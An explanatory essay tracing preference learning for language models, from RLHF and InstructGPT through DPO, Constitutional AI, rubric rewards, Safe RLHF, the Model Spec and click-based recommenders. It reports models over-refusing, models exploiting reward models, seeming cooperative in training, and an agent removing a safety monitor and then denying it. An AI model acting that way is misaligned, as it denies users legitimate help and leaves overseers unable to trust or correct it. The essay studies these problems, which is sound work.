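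The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If training raises the probability of a summary from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that the group used for news articles, the summary's score falls by 0.46 points. This is a substantial penalty because the group had scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1.

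Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three purposes. It keeps the model's writing varied, when training might otherwise settle on a few high-scoring texts. It keeps the text close to the kind the reward model was trained to score. In the style tasks, it also defines part of the goal. Contractors judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and the group relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. That part of the goal therefore came from imitating existing text rather than from anyone's choices.

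The Atari and robot experiments had no use for such a penalty, because their policies started by moving at random. GPT-2 could already write, and training could destroy that ability. For a fixed $\beta$, the best possible policy makes the dependence on the starting model explicit:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two continuations are equally likely under the starting model and one scores 0.5 higher, then with $\beta=0.1$ it ends up about 148 times as likely as the other. A continuation with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its score.

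### Happy endings and copied sentences

The style tasks needed little human work. After 5,000 choices for each style, contractors preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's for 88% of passages when judging happiness and 86% when judging description. Using 20,000 choices instead made almost no difference.

The group also tried a simulated labeller, a program trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Contractors preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the program's scores 77% of the time. These contractors came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices trained the preferred model, but the result still suggests that a program trained to recognise positive reviews is a poor measure of how happy a story is.

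Summarization went less well. With 60,000 labels, contractors preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers rightly found these figures worrying. The model had become what they called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, while skipping greetings and other preambles. A program that copied the first three sentences did slightly better with the contractors.

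Copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked summaries for accuracy, the model that copied was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 articles, while a model trained to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 and 19. The instructions told contractors to reject summaries that contained information missing from the text, but did not mention copying. Contractors may also have found that looking for copied sentences was a quick way to check accuracy. Either way, the reward model had learned a real pattern in their judgments that the researchers had not intended to teach.

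Continuing feedback seemed to help with summaries, as it had with Pong. For summaries of Reddit posts, contractors preferred the model that received new labels during training to one trained only on labels collected in advance. They preferred it 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. For the style tasks, the two ways of collecting labels worked equally well.

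In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Contractors had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when continuing an innocent passage. The contractors could report that the text was terrible, but their reports trained the model to write more of it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run, just as a worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

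### Contractors as stand-ins for researchers

Ziegler's group blamed the poor summaries mainly on the quality of the labels, and its successors changed how they worked with labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good. They hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons on their own.

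In paid training, new labellers learned which summary the researchers had preferred and why. They had to reach a minimum speed and level of agreement to stay. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with capturing the essence of the post, then clarity and accuracy. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers dismissed the labellers whose work was worst.

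The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries. The models trained using comparisons wrote longer summaries, which partly explained the preference, but after a correction for length people still preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. These models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

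The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than writing examples. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to pay labellers to spend as long writing high-quality summaries for another model to imitate.

The paper gives long-term safety as part of its motivation. A false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but the researchers expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

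### From summaries to almost any request

Two projects in 2022 extended the method from one task to almost anything a person might type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who asked for stories, lists of ideas, rewritten text and much else. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of answers. The program fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these pairs and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

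Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those from GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should draw only on the given text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

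Ouyang and colleagues described the project as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, and wanted methods that would also work for future systems. They also made a business case. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3, and they thought OpenAI could serve its customers better by investing in such training than in larger models. The result could appeal both to people worried about advanced AI and to people who only wanted a better product.

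The other project came from Anthropic, an AI company where Amodei and others from the earlier experiments now worked. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a 52-billion-parameter model for conversation. At each turn, a crowdworker saw two replies, chose one and continued from there. The researchers wanted simple techniques that could align current models and serve as a baseline for later safety work.

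This training improved large models on almost all the tests of language ability but made small models worse. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers advised caution about that result because many of the writers' questions were easy and some of the model's mistakes were hard to notice without a reference book.

### What had gone by 2022

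A simulated robot's actions change its position and what it can do next, so it has to learn which actions lead to reward later. InstructGPT received a prompt, wrote an answer, got one score, and moved on to an unrelated prompt. Ouyang and colleagues called this a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where each pull is separate from the next. The algorithm still chose the answer word by word and had to work out which words had earned the score. But nothing outside the model happened between words, so treating the whole answer as one action loses little.

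Bai's crowdworkers held real conversations, but training still scored one reply at a time and treated the earlier turns as fixed text. The user's likely response to a reply affected its score only if the reward model had learned to anticipate it. A tutor that asks a student a question may look less helpful than one that gives the solution, even if the student learns more from the question. On the other hand, this training gives a model no direct reward for steering a user over several turns.

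The hidden true reward, such as a game score, also disappeared. Ziegler's review-rating program still served as one, but summaries and conversations had no correct score. Researchers instead asked people which model they preferred, and these people often came from the same group that had supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because it can show that a model satisfies its labellers, but not that the labellers are judging what the researchers care about.

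Several smaller parts of the 2017 system changed as well.

- **The ensemble.** Ziegler's group used one reward model instead of averaging three. Stiennon's group trained between three and ten with different random starting points, then kept the most accurate.
- **Active questions.** Ziegler's group drew its texts at random instead of looking for informative pairs, and left better selection to future work. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare.
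- **The allowance for careless answers.** Stiennon and Ouyang used the plain Bradley–Terry formula, without the 10% error rate.
- **Continuous labelling.** Ziegler's group found that a bug in labelling, reward modelling or training could stop all three when they ran together. It also often discovered poor labels only after the program had used them. The group recommended collecting labels in batches, and Stiennon's did so. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

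At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues partly restored the practice of collecting human feedback during training. For about five weeks, they retrained their models roughly once a week and gave crowdworkers the new versions to judge. They did this because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. Christiano's group had given a similar reason for collecting feedback throughout training.

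The KL penalty stayed in the formula, but its role shrank. Stiennon's group used it to keep the outputs varied and similar to those the reward model had been trained on. Ouyang's group used it to limit over-optimization, and separately mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to preserve the model's other skills. Bai's group set the coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence in its experiments was usually below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A difference of 0.1 points changes a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%.

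### How far the labellers agreed

Whether a simulated robot moves to the right is a matter of fact, but careful readers can disagree about how good a summary is. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses that she never quite expresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

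The published agreement rates are hard to compare because two people picking at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The last column of this table corrects for this by rescaling each rate so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | about 60% | 25% | 47% |
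| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with contractors | 38–46% | 25% | 17–28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with labellers | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other labellers with each other | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 50% | 26% |

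(Ziegler's main text gives agreement with contractors as 38% for happy stories and 46% for Reddit summaries, while its appendix gives 44% and 38%.)

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in 2019 and 2020, but the contractors' agreement with the researchers improved, which was the aim of Stiennon's training. Anthropic's figure was close to the 2019 level again, partly because Bai's team chose to let crowdworkers mostly decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for writing varied and sophisticated conversations instead of for agreement. Early in the project, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data.

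High agreement among labellers may only show that they have learned a particular team's taste, not that their labels are right. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT follows the preferences of its labellers, of the researchers who instructed them and, through the choice of prompts, of OpenAI's customers, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

Most of the disagreement was also missing from the reward model's training data, because both OpenAI teams usually collected one label per comparison. When Stiennon's group took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A single label for the wedding post would have recorded one summary as better, but not the disagreement.

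### When safety became a kind of data

In 2017 safety was a reason for the research, but the labels were about simulated robots and video games. Ziegler's instruction to reject offensive text was an early case of labellers having to judge harm, but it was only one line in a task about happy stories.

With InstructGPT, judging harm became a regular part of the labellers' work. The researchers chose contractors partly for their ability to recognize sensitive content, and had them mark whether an answer contained violence, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. They asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because "this is what we really care about".

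The researchers had practical reasons for this. Whether an answer is harmful depends on how someone uses it, and a model that learns to refuse some requests may start refusing innocent ones. But the results reflected the training instructions. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better without that request. When a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

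Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better reply, which gave about 118,000 comparisons. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. This gave about 44,000 comparisons, in which the program treated the other reply as the better one.

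A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a harmful request, such as one for help robbing a bank, is also the most harmful. Training on both worked better, especially with large models, but some early versions told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that refusing is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score. Their data also contained few good responses to bad requests, since workers had always continued the conversation from the worse reply. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model that acted more like a hostage negotiator, explaining the problem with a request and perhaps talking the user out of it.

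Bai's team partly fixed this by including more helpfulness prompts in training. Developers could make a model more cautious or more willing to engage by changing the mixture of data. Harmlessness and helpfulness contributed to the same score, whereas in the control engineers' designs a limit on a reactor's temperature stayed fixed whatever else the controller was trying to achieve. The results described average behaviour, and the team left the worst cases for later work. It suspected that bad behaviour deserved a heavier penalty than the score gave it. It wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, but did so for simplicity because earlier projects had.

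The harmlessness data also covered only harm that a crowdworker could recognize, whereas Stiennon's group had worried about mistakes too subtle for people to notice. One of Bai's test questions was how American presidential elections work. The reward model scored a fluent answer with several errors, including the wrong number of electors, much higher than one that apologized for not knowing.

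## What was dropped as preference learning became a routine step in training language models?

The last stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning against the reward model, took a lot of compute and was often unstable, because several large models had to run together while the one in training kept generating new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips this stage and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

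### DPO in four steps

As before, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\rho$ the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training and $r$ the reward.

1. DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

2. This goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

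This is because the quantity in step 1 equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write.

3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

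4. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

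What remains is an ordinary classification problem: guess which of two answers the person picked.

To see what one update does, suppose a toy model starts with probabilities of 20% for answer A, 30% for B and 50% for C, and a person prefers A to B. Before training, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance of choosing A over B is 50%. The update raises the model's internal score for A, and lowers its score for B, by the step size times $\beta$ times the predicted chance of choosing B over A. With a step size of 10 and $\beta=0.1$, that is $10\times0.1\times0.5=0.5$. The new probabilities are 32.6% for A, 18.0% for B and 49.4% for C, and the predicted chance of choosing A over B rises to 52.5%. The next correction is slightly smaller, because the predicted chance of choosing B over A has fallen to 47.5%. When Rafailov's group did not weight updates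 by this chance, the language model could degenerate.

The person never judged C, and the formula doesn't include it. The loss would be the same if A and B both fell to a tenth of their new probabilities and the remaining 95% went to C, even if C were a terrible answer.

### Results from small models

In the first experiment, the models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A program that recognizes positive reviews supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward. They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that most RLHF projects used. At any distance from the starting model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

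The second experiment reused the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's group had collected. GPT-4, as judge, rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time.

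The evidence from dialogue is weaker. The researchers tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or setting that made it outperform Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training. They instead compared DPO with a stand-in for PPO, which generated 128 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well with far less computation. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters, so the experiments did not show how well DPO would work at the size of GPT-3.

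Rafailov and colleagues wanted a simple method because reinforcement learning was hard to apply to large models. They said theirs was stable and needed less computation and very little tuning. Their introduction mentions safety as one of several reasons for controlling what a model does. But they don't discuss how people could oversee a system more capable than themselves, the problem that had led Christiano to start working on preference learning.

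### Losing the reward model and the fresh labels

DPO does not produce a separate reward model. Besides training one policy with such a model, developers can test it on examples they choose, use it to pick the best of several answers, or train another model against it.

DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues expected users to rely on public datasets instead of collecting new judgments, and the model generates no text during training, so nobody can correct bad behavior that develops in that time. Frozen labels caused the same problem in the Pong experiment. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had also learned a policy without a reward function in 2012, but their program kept querying the expert.

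Rafailov's group replied to the first complaint in their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ is a reward, and anyone who has both models can calculate it for any answer. The group proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses this implicit reward to score new answers during training.

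However, the implicit reward seems to be less accurate than a separate reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), separately trained preference models were better at classifying newly generated answers. Even if the implicit reward were more accurate, it couldn't provide an independent check on the policy, because it is high wherever training has made an answer more likely. A separate reward model can give such an answer a low score.

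Most of the evidence favours online training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. He and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. As offline DPO moved the model away from its starting point, the model kept getting better at predicting human choices it had not seen, but the share of its answers that beat the starting model's rose at first and then fell. In a comparable run of reinforcement learning, the reward and the quality of the answers rose together. Close to the starting point, though, DPO gave better answers than reinforcement learning for the same amount of change. Offline training therefore looks efficient for small adjustments and unreliable for large ones, but this evidence comes from one dataset and a team that was promoting a hybrid of offline and online training.

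*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* also reports that repeated rounds of DPO on new answers consistently beat a single offline round. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defends research on offline methods but acknowledges earlier findings that online training often works better. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward, as the example of answer C illustrates. It also says that offline training is attractive mainly because DPO can learn from any model's answers.

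Online training brought back the use of answers generated during training, but people usually don't judge them. According to He and colleagues, online versions of DPO typically use a reward model trained beforehand, or an automatic check, to do the judging. In the 2017 system, people judged the new behaviour themselves.

### Judges that are also language models

Human comparisons for language models cost far more than the Atari labels had. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. The data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and much of the early work may be unusable. A team that isn't ready to train on the data as it arrives can waste most of it, because the comparisons should involve answers from the current model or a closely related one. He reports that many new teams therefore skip human data and use judgments from AI systems.

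The best-known way of doing this, Constitutional AI, began with a different aim. Anthropic published it in December 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, rewrites it, and trains on the revision. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness people contributed mainly the list of principles. Rafailov and colleagues call this "only weak supervision from humans".

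Anthropic presented Constitutional AI as a step towards using AI to supervise AI, which addressed the original concern that people may not be able to judge more capable systems by themselves. The method resembles the assisted judging that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. People can also read some of its standards, whereas tens of thousands of crowdworkers' choices are hard to inspect. But in Leike's plan the assistants help a person decide, while in Constitutional AI a language model chooses between each pair of responses. If it shares a blind spot with the model in training, no one else checks that choice. The experiments dealt with harms that people can recognize, so they could not test supervision beyond human ability.

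Researchers have since used AI judges mainly to save money. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a system that carries out research tasks on the web. The system attempts each task several times, and a language model scores the attempts for logic, accuracy and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in all. *OffSeeker* then applies DPO to these pairs to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning. The training formula still treats the pairs as preferences, although they all come from a language model's scores.

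### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers need no judge because they can use a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known one or running a program's unit tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made this approach famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1.

R1 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then counts as $(1-0.25)/0.43$, or about 1.7, and each wrong one as about −0.6. Training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these values. This comparison uses numerical rewards and does not involve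 the Bradley–Terry model.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its reasoning experiments because it had found that a model trained for a long time could exploit their errors, as Leike and colleagues had feared. It returned to rewards specified by hand.

Where a reliable check exists, it does address the original concern. An answer key works equally well however capable the solver is, and a person who could never have found a proof can trust a program that verifies it. But a check protects only against the failures it tests for. Software can pass every test and still leak private data if no test covers that, and a correct final answer may come from faulty reasoning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but can't by itself settle what "helpful and safe" should mean,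 because people disagree about the values involved.

### Scoring rubrics

From 2025, researchers tried to extend this approach to essays, advice and reports by using rubrics, which are lists of criteria like those a teacher uses for marking. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the results add up to a reward. This leaves open where the criteria come from.

In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model reads a question and seven answers ranked by quality, then writes three to five criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The criteria stay fixed during training. The answers and GPT-4's ranking of them come from Nectar, a public dataset, so one language model is turning another's preferences into rules.

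*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with generating images and other media, stays closer to recorded preferences. For each labelled pair, a program writes five candidate rubrics, and a verifier checks whether each one supports the original choice. This removes rubrics that contradict the label, but it can't show that the person chose for the reason a rubric gives, since a rubric about lighting and one about composition may both favor the same picture.

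The same problem affects generative reward models, which write a critique of the answers before judging them. Such a model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore uses a limited number of human critiques to train the model's explanations as well as its verdicts. It tests the explanations on cases where all the compared models chose correctly, measuring how closely each critique agrees with the human one. Writing a critique demands more of people than choosing an answer, but it recovers some of what a comparison leaves out.

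Long research reports are a better test of oversight, because few people have time to check one thoroughly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a program to write rubrics that agree with people's choices between reports. The paper measures how well the rubrics predicted those choices and how well they worked as a training signal, but does not check every criterion directly. Language models judged the reports from the systems trained with these rubrics. If people had preferred a report because it looked thorough, a rubric that rewarded the appearance of thoroughness would have scored well.

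Rubrics make a judgment easier to inspect and break it into smaller parts, as Leike's assistants were supposed to do. This helps with oversight if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is easy to check whether an answer cites at least three sources, but judging whether it draws the right conclusion from them may be as hard as the original task.

### How much human preference data developers still use

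Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not publicly known. Even among models that anyone can download, he knew of none in 2026 that came with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

DeepSeek's description of how it trained its V4 models includes no stage called RLHF. DeepSeek says it trained separate expert models for different subjects, through imitation and then GRPO. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own answers and learns from how the experts would have continued them. Kili Technology, which sells training data, reports that for tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with a generative one. Kili says this reduced the need for large-scale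 human labelling but still required data with rubrics. How much labelling remains is not public. NVIDIA, which distributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists the labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

People still do much of the work. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. Developers also pay people to write the prompts that determine which subjects a model trains on, and to create tasks that are difficult for the best systems. Much of this work is choosing what to train on, before there are any answers to compare.

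### Separate limits on harm

While some researchers were simplifying RLHF, others were adding safety measures to it. Bai and colleagues had put helpfulness and harmlessness into one score. *Safe RLHF*, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023, separates them again. Labellers compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The program fits a reward model $r$ to the judgments of helpfulness and a cost model $c$ to the judgments of harm. The safe and unsafe labels give the cost model the zero that comparisons alone can't supply. Training then looks for

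$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le 0$$

In practice, the program maximizes $r-\lambda c$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. While the average cost is above zero, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the limit is met, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more again, so developers no longer have to guess the right mixture of data in advance.

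The design resembles the control engineers' separation of safety from preference, but is weaker in two respects. Its limit applies to the average cost across answers, whereas a barrier function applies to every movement. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the constraint holds. The cost model is also a neural network fitted to labellers' judgments, so it assigns no cost to harm that labellers can't recognize. *Safe RLHF* handles the conflict between helpfulness and harm better than a single score does, but does not help with the problem of more capable systems.

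In 2024, OpenAI used another method, rule-based rewards. Its researchers broke the desired behaviour into short statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer judges the user". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and a weighted sum of the estimates is added to the score from a helpfulness reward model. If the company changes its policy on refusals, it can rewrite a few statements instead of commissioning new labels. Because the scores are added together, a high helpfulness score can still outweigh a broken rule. The method also assumes that the grading model can detect broken rules, which is much harder when the rule concerns subtle errors in medical advice than when it concerns apologies.

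### Published descriptions of how a model should behave

InstructGPT's labellers worked from OpenAI's instructions, and users mostly saw the results. In 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the Spec, some instructions have more authority than others, so a user can change the tone of an answer but can't override a rule against helping to make a bomb. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", because it sets out the intended behaviour and leaves the training methods open. It is meant mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake.

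This shows who decided what counts as good, which pooled comparisons had hidden, but it doesn't ensure that the model complies. OpenAI says its models fall short because training lags behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and can't cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Deliberative alignment trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, which OpenAI considers helpful but incomplete.

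OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight. The revised text warns against literal obedience, against privately deciding what somebody really wants, and against optimizing for "immediate approval", which is close to what a labeller's quick choice between two answers measures. GPT should point out consequences the user may have missed, then let the user decide.

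Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed a new section that requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to keep its actions understandable, and to report signs that it or its supervision has gone wrong. He objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. He also regretted that OpenAI now lets users override the rule on controlling side effects.

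The new section addresses Christiano's concern more directly than DPO, *Safe RLHF* or rule-based rewards do, by asking the more capable system to help people supervise it. But in training, a model that has learned only to look cooperative would give many of the same answers as one that is cooperative, so judges who see only the answers can't easily tell them apart. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that it is testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

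## What did recommender systems assume, and what happened when chatbots used the same signals?

OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec warns against optimizing for immediate approval. Search engines and recommender systems had by then been learning from a similar signal for two decades. They learn from what people click, buy or watch, because companies can collect this evidence continuously and at almost no cost. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. Chatbot companies later began training on their own users' reactions and ran into problems that researchers had already described in recommender systems.

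### Clicks as comparisons

People rarely look far down a list of search results, so their clicks depend on how the list is ranked as well as on which pages they prefer. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims cited records from a university search engine that had used three ranking methods of clearly different quality. The average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3. People had chosen the most promising links in front of them, however good or bad the list was.

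Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. Suppose somebody reads a list of results from the top and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. They presumably saw link 2 and passed over it, so link 3 beats link 2. Link 7 likewise beats links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 adds no comparison because there is no link above it. One search yields five comparisons without the user having to answer a question. A program then fits a score to the comparisons with the same margin rule that APRIL later used for robots.

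About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund tried the resulting search engine, which combined results from Google and four competitors. After 260 queries, Joachims compared the learned ranking with Google's by merging the two into one list, arranged so that people reading from the top always saw nearly equal numbers of links from each. They clicked on more of the learned ranking's links on 29 of 88 queries and more of Google's on 13. On the other 46, they clicked equally often on both or not at all. The learned score favoured pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, a bias that suits computer scientists better than the general public.

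Joachims's *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search* later reported an eye-tracking study that supported this reading of clicks. Clicks accurately showed which of two pages should rank higher for a given query. This claim is narrow because someone who types a query has already stated a goal, and the click only shows which page seems to serve it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommenders often work without a query. A click in a video feed then also has to serve as evidence of the user's goal.

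### Experiments on live users

A log of past clicks covers only the rankings that people have already seen. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, let the program choose what to compare next. In a dueling bandits problem, a gambler never sees what a slot machine pays, only which of two machines did better. For two ranking methods $w$ and $w'$ with hidden values $v(w)$ and $v(w')$,

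$$P(w \text{ beats } w')=\sigma\big(v(w)-v(w')\big)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon(w,w')$$

Here $P$ is the fraction of users who prefer the results of $w$, and $\varepsilon$ is how far that fraction lies from one half. If $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The program tries a small random change to its current ranking method and merges the two sets of results, as in Dortmund. If users prefer the changed version, it moves a little in that direction. Like the 2017 Atari system, it therefore keeps collecting judgments of its newest behaviour. But a labeller who watches a bad clip loses only a few seconds, while a person who gets bad search results loses what they came for. Yue and Joachims counted this cost as regret:

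$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\varepsilon(w^*,w_t)+\varepsilon(w^*,w'_t)\big]$$

where $w^*$ is the best method and $w_t$ and $w'_t$ are the two on trial in round $t$. If 60% of users would prefer the best method to one of them and 55% would prefer it to the other, the round adds 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

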